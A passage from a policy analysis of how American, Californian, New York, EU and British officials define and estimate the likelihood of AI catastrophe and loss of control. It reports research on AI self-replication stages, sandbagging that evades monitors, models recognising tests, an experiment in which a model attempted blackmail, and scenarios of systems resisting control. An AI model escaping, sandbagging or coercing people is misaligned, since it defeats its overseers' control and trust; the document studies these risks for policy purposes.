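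The bill calls for measuring the likelihood of catastrophe but doesn't make action conditional on it. Developers would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and other materials on request. Anyone who released an advanced model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming result and still release the model unless Congress passed another law.

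The definitions would also make the figures hard to interpret. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which an AI system "behaves contrary to its instruction" or operates beyond its intended scope. Behaviour "harmful to humanity" is only one of seven alternatives in the definition. A chatbot that writes 600 words when asked for 500 would arguably qualify, as would a system that prevents its own shutdown. The chance of at least one such incident is close to 100% for any widely used model, so the figure would not measure the risk of catastrophe unless the department reported the milder and graver cases separately.

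The bill's most drastic measure does depend on how likely an outcome is. The department would prepare options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", to use if superintelligence "seems likely to arise". The senators didn't define "likely" or specify a time period. On the British probability yardstick, the word would mean a 55–75% chance, so the department would start using these options late, when superintelligence was already more likely than not.

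The latest action that the bill-tracking site LegisLetter lists for S. 2938 is its referral to a committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) reported that the federal government was perceived as unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risks within five to ten years.

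The executive branch may be acting without such a law. In an August 2026 letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced AI models, including the "public process and standards" by which it judges them. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days. If officials restrict a model because it could be dangerous, its developer can't prepare for the decision or contest it without knowing what level of danger officials consider too high.

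### California's SB 1047 and "unreasonable risk"

California came closer than Congress to making developers liable for catastrophic risk. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), describes an early version of a bill to make developers adopt safeguards "to prevent critical harms". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, also titled *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter from current and former AI company employees, who warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", though the bill also covered far less severe harms.

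Legislators passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), at the end of August 2024. A "critical harm" could take several forms:

- **Weapons:** "mass casualties" from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattacks:** mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from attacks on critical infrastructure.
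- **Autonomous conduct:** harm on the same scale from an AI model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
- **Other grave harms:** threats to public safety of comparable severity.

A harm counted only if the model had caused or "materially enabled" it. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and could not release a model that posed one. An earlier version had required "reasonable assurance", which sounds closer to a guarantee.

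Whether a risk is "unreasonable" depends partly on how likely the harm is. American courts often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this formula, a person is negligent if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Governments make the same comparison in break-even calculations.

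If a safety test costs $20 million and the possible harm is $500 million, skipping the test is negligent when the test would have reduced the chance of harm by more than 4 percentage points. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but they do weigh likelihood against severity and cost. SB 1047 would therefore have left developers to estimate the likelihood of harm before release, and judges and juries to estimate it afterwards. This is normal for product safety, where courts can draw on years of accidents, but no such record existed for AI-enabled mass casualties.

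Zoe Lofgren, a Silicon Valley congresswoman and the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected in an August 2024 letter to the bill's author that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. Several other California Democrats in Congress joined her in asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Critics in industry and universities also argued that developers of open models could not control how other people used those models.

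The word "existential" described the bill poorly, because its threshold for damage was $500 million. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did roughly $10 billion of damage without advanced AI. An AI model's material contribution to such a disaster was still hypothetical in 2024. Lofgren's objection was stronger on that point, since the case for the bill relied on what future models might be able to do. But lawmakers who waited for a demonstrated catastrophe before acting could not prevent the first one.

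Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, although his veto message agreed that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, not on whether they were used in high-risk settings, and said that a small specialised model might be equally dangerous. He did not call the harms improbable. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities. His objection to the bill's scope is reasonable, but he didn't say what the analysis would have to find before he would support restrictions.

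### From liability to disclosure

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on what to do next. Three academics led the group, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised SB 1047. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, argued that evidence should include simulations, modelling and lessons from other industries as well as observed harms. It pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it will do extensive damage.

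The comparison works less well for AI, because researchers have no tested theory of it like the one physicists used to calculate a bomb's energy. The Californian experts wrote that they were uncertain whether people who warned of the most extreme risks were right, but that if they were, the consequences of doing nothing now would be extremely serious. They recommended mainly fairly cheap measures, such as transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting.

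California's next law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), followed most of this advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

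Lawmakers wrote loss of control into a statute and set a threshold of harm for it. A model that escapes supervision but harms nobody does not meet the definition of a catastrophe, though the developer may have to report the incident if the model deceived the developer and the incident showed that catastrophic risk was materially higher.

In SB 53, "foreseeable" excludes disasters that nobody could reasonably have anticipated, and "material" excludes trivial risks. Neither word is defined by a percentage. In securities law, American courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its magnitude, so a small chance of an enormous loss can be material. SB 53 doesn't explicitly adopt that test, but if courts read it the same way, a developer could not dismiss a risk merely because it was improbable.

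New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a provision much like SB 1047's. The provision would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "mass casualties", undefined | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | at least 100 deaths or serious injuries |
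| Damage | at least $500 million for most categories | more than $1 billion | at least $1 billion |
| Likelihood | "unreasonable risk" | "foreseeable and material risk" | "unreasonable risk" |
| Main duty | take reasonable care and withhold models that pose such a risk | publish a safety framework and follow it | withhold models that pose such a risk |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The agreed version was based on California's law, so it dropped the ban and made publication and reporting the main duties. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Under the agreement, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

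The thresholds in these laws are low compared with other uses of "catastrophic". An incident that killed 51 people or cost slightly more than $1 billion would rate as "moderate" in the UK's National Risk Register, 3 out of 5 for impact. Under the federal act of 2022, a catastrophe has to set back civilisation. SB 53 therefore covers events that are far more likely than extinction, and a lawmaker could support it while regarding extinction as impossible. Lofgren's objection is much weaker against such a law, which mostly requires developers to explain and report what they do.

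### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, defines risk as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of ...". A systemic risk is one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The harmful effects must be able to spread widely, but the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage.

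The European Commission can apply the rules without an estimate of probability. The law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". Computing power is easy to verify, unlike the chance of a catastrophe, but it doesn't measure the probability or severity of harm, which together define risk.

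Loss of control appears in the act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but create no duties. One recital repeats the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Diplomats had agreed on that vague wording for a text with no legal force, and it now helps explain what companies have to assess.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gave a more precise explanation. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the act. Its chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that every signatory has to examine: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a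 model", and sets no minimum level of harm.

Signatories then have to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each risk. They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, either in words, such as "unlikely, with high impact", or in numbers, such as a range of percentages with a range of losses in euros. They must also set criteria in advance for how much risk they will accept, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable.

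OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign and has to show by other means that it complies with the act. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission power to enforce them, with fines, from 2 August 2026.

### Estimates from companies

The code requires signatories to estimate the probability that their models will contribute to a loss of control, although no government had published an official estimate of that danger. The usual reasons for not giving a number, such as the lack of past cases and of an agreed method, apply to companies too. The drafters therefore accepted rough verbal estimates and asked companies to allow for uncertainty, which governments could also have done.

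It isn't inconsistent to require an estimate of the risk from OpenAI and not from the European Commission, because the company's task is easier in some respects. A company judges one model, with known safeguards, and can test it before release. Its staff know more about the model than any civil servant does. A government would have to judge the combined danger from every developer's models, including foreign ones and those that nobody has built yet.

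Estimating the total risk to the public requires combining the companies' individual estimates. Suppose ten developers each put the yearly chance of a catastrophe from their own model at 0.5% and consider that acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9% a year, or roughly 40% over ten years. No single company is responsible for that total, and none can calculate it without the others' figures. The Commission's AI Office receives the signatories' reports and could try to combine their estimates, but it can't combine verbal scores such as "moderate" unless the companies use the same scale.

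Companies also choose their own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny, whereas nuclear operators have to meet a public limit. A developer that sets its own limit is tempted to produce an estimate just below it. Regulators can challenge a weak justification, but they have no official estimate to compare with the developer's.

California's SB 53 asks less of large developers. They must set thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", assess their models against them and publish summaries of the results, but they don't have to give a probability. A developer can comply by reporting that a model has not reached a dangerous level of skill in biology, without saying how likely anyone is to use the model in an attack.

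The public will see only part of what the companies conclude. Under the European code, signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. In California, large developers also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but those summaries are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised annual report on safety incidents, but the law doesn't require the report to include the companies' risk assessments.

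## Security services, Parliament and the second international report, 2025–2026

From mid-2025, British officials knew more about what AI systems could do, and some began to plan for losing control of one. The head of MI5 raised the danger in public, government testers measured some of the abilities an AI system would need to escape control, and ministers faced repeated questions in Parliament. Officials became a little firmer that the danger was possible, but they still didn't say how likely it was.

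### A study of loss-of-control emergencies

In July 2025, the policy institute RAND Europe published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study of what governments should do if people start to lose control of an AI system. The UK government commissioned the study, according to the House of Lords Library. It defined loss of control as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The international report of January 2025 had used a narrower definition, under which people have no clear path to regaining control. An AI agent that disrupted hospital computers for a day before engineers stopped it might meet RAND's definition but not the international report's.

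The RAND researchers called the risks "increasingly plausible" and listed deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication as warning signs. Their phrase means that the chance of harm is rising, but it doesn't specify how high that chance is. It could describe a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand, or from 10% to 20%. The year before, another RAND team, working for the US government, had found "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could happen within 30 years. The two findings are compatible, because a takeover is a much more extreme event than a failure of oversight, but they leave readers with very different impressions.

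Somani and colleagues found that governments were poorly prepared. Experts had not agreed on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection depended mostly on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, and a model might behave differently during testing. Nobody had set a clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection might not contain a system, especially one that already controlled significant resources.

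Their recommendations included a shared definition, criteria for detection, protection for whistleblowers and regular drills at AI companies. They also wanted governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents. Most of these measures make sense without an official estimate of likelihood, although governments would need some idea of it to decide how much emergency capacity to build.

### The MI5 speech

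Sir Ken McCallum, director general of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, gave his annual update on threats on 16 October 2025. Most of it concerned terrorism, Russia, Iran and China. He said that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, and that the number of people under investigation for involvement in state threats had risen by 35% in a year.

McCallum (2025) had no such figures for autonomous AI, which he discussed near the end of *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*. He said MI5 needed to examine "potential future risks" from AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the danger of hype, was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and was on the whole optimistic about technology. But he said it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm".

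"Reckless" describes people's behaviour, and it implies that the chance of an event is large enough for a sensible person to take into account, without specifying the chance. How large it must be depends on how much effort the response takes. McCallum was asking only that organisations such as MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute think deeply about the problem, which takes little effort, so a very small chance would justify it. He did not call for a new law, and his argument would not be enough to support an expensive one.

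UK intelligence analysts have a standard set of phrases for likelihood, but McCallum used none of them for AI in his speech. MI5 may still have had a private estimate, since a public speech is not an intelligence assessment.

People who quoted McCallum kept only some of his qualifications. Holden (2025), reporting for Reuters, kept the remark about Hollywood but cut the one about optimism. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, used the phrase "potential future risks" in the formal question for a House of Lords debate, but in his speech he quoted McCallum as warning about "risks" from such systems, without the words "potential future" (Hansard, 2026). Lord Leong replied for the government that the warning was about responsibility, not panic or science fiction.

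### New evidence on evading control

Bengio's team decided that AI was changing too quickly for an annual report, so it published two shorter updates in late 2025. The first, in October, covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The House of Lords Library cites both this update and the January report when it states that experts agree current systems cannot undermine human control. The second, in November, covered safeguards and how developers manage risk.

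The most detailed official evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which ministers had renamed from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. That December, the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of two years of tests on more than 30 advanced systems.

The institute wrote that in a worst case, unintended behaviour "could lead to catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". It added that many experts took this possibility seriously and that the outcome, though uncertain, was severe enough to deserve close attention. These statements describe loss of control as possible and report experts' concern, but do not include experts' estimates of its probability. The institute also warned that its work "should not be read as a forecast".

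It concentrated on two abilities that could help an AI system escape control. One is self-replication, in which a model makes new copies of itself without anyone telling it to. To do this over the internet, a model would have to:

- obtain its own weights, the numbers that make up the model;
- obtain computing power, for example by passing a bank's identity checks and renting a server;
- copy itself onto that server;
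- keep its access to the server.

The institute had 20 tests of the skills involved and reported results for 11. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves and keep their access.

The success rate jumped from 5% to 60% on simplified versions of the real tasks. A real escape would require several successes in a row without anyone noticing, so 60% isn't the chance that a model could escape. For illustration, a model with a 60% chance at each of the four stages would complete all four about 13% of the time, even if nobody was trying to stop it. The institute judged that models were "currently unlikely" to succeed in real conditions.

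That judgement is an official estimate, but only of whether an attempt would succeed. It does not cover whether a model would make an attempt or how much damage would follow, and the institute did not attach a percentage to "unlikely" in that passage.

The other ability is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A model that did this could hide a dangerous skill until after its release. Researchers had found that some models could sandbag when told to, subtly enough to fool automated monitors. The institute then searched more than 2,700 records of its own past tests for unprompted sandbagging. It found no models that reasoned openly about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what the models wrote down, and the institute acknowledged that they might be sandbagging in ways it couldn't detect.

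The institute's results show that some of the abilities needed for active loss of control improved quickly. The results include no evidence that models were trying to replicate or sandbag of their own accord. The danger had therefore probably grown since 2023, but these tests could not show how large it was then.

AI minister Kanishka Narayan used a shortened version of the institute's wording in a written answer, which the House of Lords Library dates to 17 December, the day before the institute's report came out. He said that many experts took loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention". The part the library quotes omits the institute's reason, that the outcome was uncertain but severe.

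### The delayed AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. In March 2025, a minister said the government was still refining its proposals and would consult the public. The Guardian reported in June that ministers had dropped a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next parliamentary session. On 3 December, technology secretary Liz Kendall told MPs she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of "a big all-encompassing bill".

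MPs debated AI safety a week later, and three of them treated how little is known about AI as a reason to restrict it. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent who opened the debate, said that extreme risks "cannot be dismissed", and that if Parliament didn't regulate at the right time it might be too late to regain control (Hansard (2025)). Labour's Sarah Russell worried that people were putting AI into military hardware without fully understanding how the models worked. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru supported a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

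Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, said that AI gives different answers to the same question, so nobody can test it in the usual way by comparing the output with an expected result. He thought Parliament should therefore regulate how people use AI, just as it regulates cars rather than wheels. He called future general AI "a whole new question". Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, thought it naive at best to expect hostile states to follow international rules on AI, and said that the government's indecision about a bill was itself deterring investment.

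Narayan replied that, for nearly all AI, regulators should focus on the point of use, where they could act most easily. Existing laws on discrimination, data protection and competition already applied there. He would not say when a bill might come, because "The Government do not speculate on legislation".

In the Lords on 8 January, Leong said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, ten or twenty years. Without a shared scientific understanding, he warned, governments risked "underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". This is close to the evidence dilemma that Bengio's team had described a year earlier. Leong used the point to argue for more research, and personally doubted that one bill could cover everything. Baroness Cass, a crossbencher, instead feared that there might be less than five years in which to act, and wanted legislation before "the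 point of no return".

The ministers' approach suits many harms. If a bank's AI system discriminates against women, a regulator can fine the bank. The approach works less well for loss of control, because a model might cause harm inside the company that built it, before any bank or hospital has bought it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, raised a similar objection when he asked Leong whether regulating users gave developers of general AI "a free pass". Leong answered that AI had several layers and that the government was still working out which to regulate.

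Baroness Harding, a Conservative, offered a precedent for making rules early. In the 1980s, Mary Warnock's committee on fertility research proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos older than 14 days. Scientists could then keep an embryo alive for only a couple of days. The committee did not have to forecast when the technology would arrive, and its rule has lasted for 40 years. But a limit on AI would need a measure that inspectors could check. An embryo's age is easy to count, whereas people still mean very different things by artificial general intelligence, as Viscount Camrose complained in the same debate.

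Some peers doubted that superintelligence was the main problem and raised concerns that did not depend on an estimate of when it might arrive. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party was sceptical that language models would reach human-level intelligence, and was more concerned about relying on AI that needs electricity and data links. She pointed to a power cut in Berlin that week, which had hit 45,000 households and four hospitals. Baroness Kidron thought AI would evade control because people had designed systems in which "no one is responsible", not because it suddenly became clever.

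### Numbers and incidents in the debates

As the government had offered no likelihood, members who wanted one quoted other people's.

| Date | Member | Figure | Source the member gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Iqbal Mohamed | more than 50% | Geoffrey Hinton |
| 8 January 2026 | Lord Fairfax | 10–25% | the chief executive of Anthropic |
| 29 January 2026 | Lord Strasburger | at least 10%, according to a majority of AI researchers | a 2022 survey |
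| 29 January 2026 | Lord Strasburger | 5–20% | "Reviews of expert reviews" |

None of the members gave a date by which the catastrophe would happen. The figures they quoted are reported opinions, mostly from the more worried side of the debate, and nobody quoted the much lower estimates from superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Strasburger's "majority" may also be slightly too strong. In the larger survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, the share of researchers who gave a chance of at least 10% was no higher than 51% for any wording of the question, and below half for some.

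Members also cited recent incidents, some of which had little to do with loss of control. Mohamed described a cyber-espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's Claude model to do 80–90% of the work. The campaign is strong evidence of misuse, but the attackers were directing the model. Lord Goldsmith called an experiment in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer "a glimpse" of what losing control looks like. The experiment shows how a model can act against the people it works for, although the researchers had set up an imaginary company to put models under pressure. In the debate on 29 January, Baroness Neville-Jones said that an AI program had already escaped onto the internet, but gave no details. Six weeks earlier, the UK AI Security Institute had reported no evidence so far of models trying to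 replicate spontaneously.

The debate on 29 January was about a much more drastic policy, an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. Lord Hunt, the Labour peer who asked for the debate, said that countries had agreed to reduce nuclear arsenals during the Cold War and to ban chemical weapons in the 1990s (Hansard (2026)). Strasburger called a moratorium "our only hope" and said that even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation. Neville-Jones agreed that the danger was real and that a moratorium was highly desirable, but thought it impossible in the short term because the US would not cooperate while Donald Trump was president.

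Lord Tarassenko, the Oxford engineer who had called extrapolation inexact in 2023, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted ministers to consult on regulating general AI and on requiring companies to submit their models for testing, which was voluntary at the time.

Tarassenko could have accepted Strasburger's figure of 5–20% and still opposed the moratorium. An unenforced ban does very little to reduce the risk, and could increase it if careful developers obey the ban and reckless ones don't. The peers therefore disagreed mainly about whether a ban would work, which a better estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe would not have settled.

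Three days before Hunt's debate, a minister told the Lords that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable, but that AI capabilities were "almost certain" to keep growing (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI*). The government was willing to say how likely progress was, as its scientists had been in 2023, but not how likely that progress was to cause a disaster. Baroness Lloyd, replying to the debate for the government, began with AI's "transformative potential for the UK" (Hansard's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

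### The second International AI Safety Report

Bengio's team published the second International AI Safety Report in February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in Delhi. Like the January 2025 report, it found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It still described experts as divided about the likelihood and gave no overall estimate of its own.

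The International AI Safety Report 2026 said it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. In January 2025, the idea that a model might behave well only under supervision had been largely theoretical. If models can recognise tests, a good result is weaker evidence of safety, and any estimate of the danger is more likely to be too high or too low.

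The report also drew on OECD scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress ranges from a stall to a sharp acceleration. These give context for the first report's conditional judgement about capabilities, but they do not turn it into an overall likelihood of catastrophe because they address only the speed of progress.

Officials could use the report for planning without such a figure. RAND Europe worked with the AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, to turn it into crisis exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played cabinet members in a simulated AI emergency. Because an exercise assumes that the emergency has happened, it can reveal gaps in the response, such as officials not knowing whom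 to call, but not how likely such an emergency is.

### "Potentially even existential harms"

The British government's strongest wording came on 15 June 2026, in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office listed among its key findings that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention". In its 2023 paper, it had said only that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat. It now said that existential harm was possible, though it hedged the claim with both "could" and "potentially". Neither paper is a statement of policy.

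The condition "without government intervention" is also new. It makes the finding a warning about what might happen if governments did nothing, so someone who expected strict regulation could accept it and still think the actual danger is small.

The office developed the scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the science department. It wrote them so policymakers could test their plans, and grouped them by how far AI advances.

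| Scenario for 2030 | AI's abilities | Safety and control |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | agents occasionally delete files unexpectedly; defences generally keep up with attackers |
| Open Frontier | as in Slow Burn | widespread malicious use and serious incidents, including rogue systems |
| Augmented Growth | matches most people at most cognitive tasks | shared international standards keep systems mostly secure |
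| Transformation Economy | as in Augmented Growth | systems are generally safe, but many office workers lose their jobs |
| Take-Off | better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | systems resist control and could cause severe harm |

In the most dangerous scenario of 2023, evaluators could not tell whether a new AI system was hiding something. The systems in Take-Off have secret goals, which they picked up by accident during training. They try to gain influence and already have significant control over critical systems. Angela McLean, who had told the Lords committee in 2023 that nobody could describe the route to an AI catastrophe in engineering terms, wrote the foreword. Take-Off describes part of such a route, but its events were chosen to challenge policymakers, so the scenario is not evidence that they will happen.

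Rogue systems also cause problems in Open Frontier, where progress has slowed. The office wrote that AI systems operating outside human control could do significant harm "even without dramatic capability improvements". The January 2025 international report had judged that systems were unlikely to gain the abilities needed for loss of control if progress was slow. The two statements are consistent if the office meant milder incidents that people could eventually contain, but its finding did not define what counts as operating outside human control.

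The report treats estimates of how likely each scenario is as "outside the scope of this report". It argues that scenarios suit deep uncertainty, which more data or probability calculations can't resolve. That is a good reason to use scenarios to find weaknesses in a plan, but it is less helpful to a department that has to divide its budget between retraining workers, which matters most in Transformation Economy, and defending against rogue AI, which matters most in Take-Off.

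Ministers continued to answer questions about catastrophe by talking about more familiar subjects. On 3 February, the government told peers that it would "legislate where necessary", but would do so carefully (Hansard). On 20 May, an MP asked what enforceable standards ministers would introduce for AI systems that could pose existential risks on a par with nuclear weapons. The minister pointed to existing rules at the point of use and to new powers over chatbots (Hansard). The chatbot powers may protect children, but they don't address the danger the MP described. In June, Lord Holmes was still asking ministers how they assessed the case for a cross-sector AI bill (Hansard (2026)). In July, a minister answered a question about AI legislation by mentioning a "regulation for growth Bill" and the work of the AI Security Institute (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

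### Official likelihoods by December 2026

The British government did not estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe or a loss of control in any of these statements. The closest it came was the AI Security Institute's judgement that models were unlikely to copy themselves successfully in real conditions, which applied only to the models of 2025. The likelihoods in the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review of November 2026 concerned human attackers, and the National Risk Register still had no score for AI itself.

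A government somewhere may have made an estimate, since many countries keep their own risk registers and some assessments are secret. McCallum's speech and the RAND study show that British officials took the subject seriously enough to have discussed the odds in private, but not that they had agreed on any.

China has gone further than Britain in one respect, by listing AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics in its national emergency plan of February 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) takes this as a sign that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks, which the paper defines as events on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. That interpretation is plausible, but "security incidents" could also cover much smaller failures. Listing these incidents commits officials to monitoring and prevention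 but does not establish whether an AI disaster is as likely as an earthquake.
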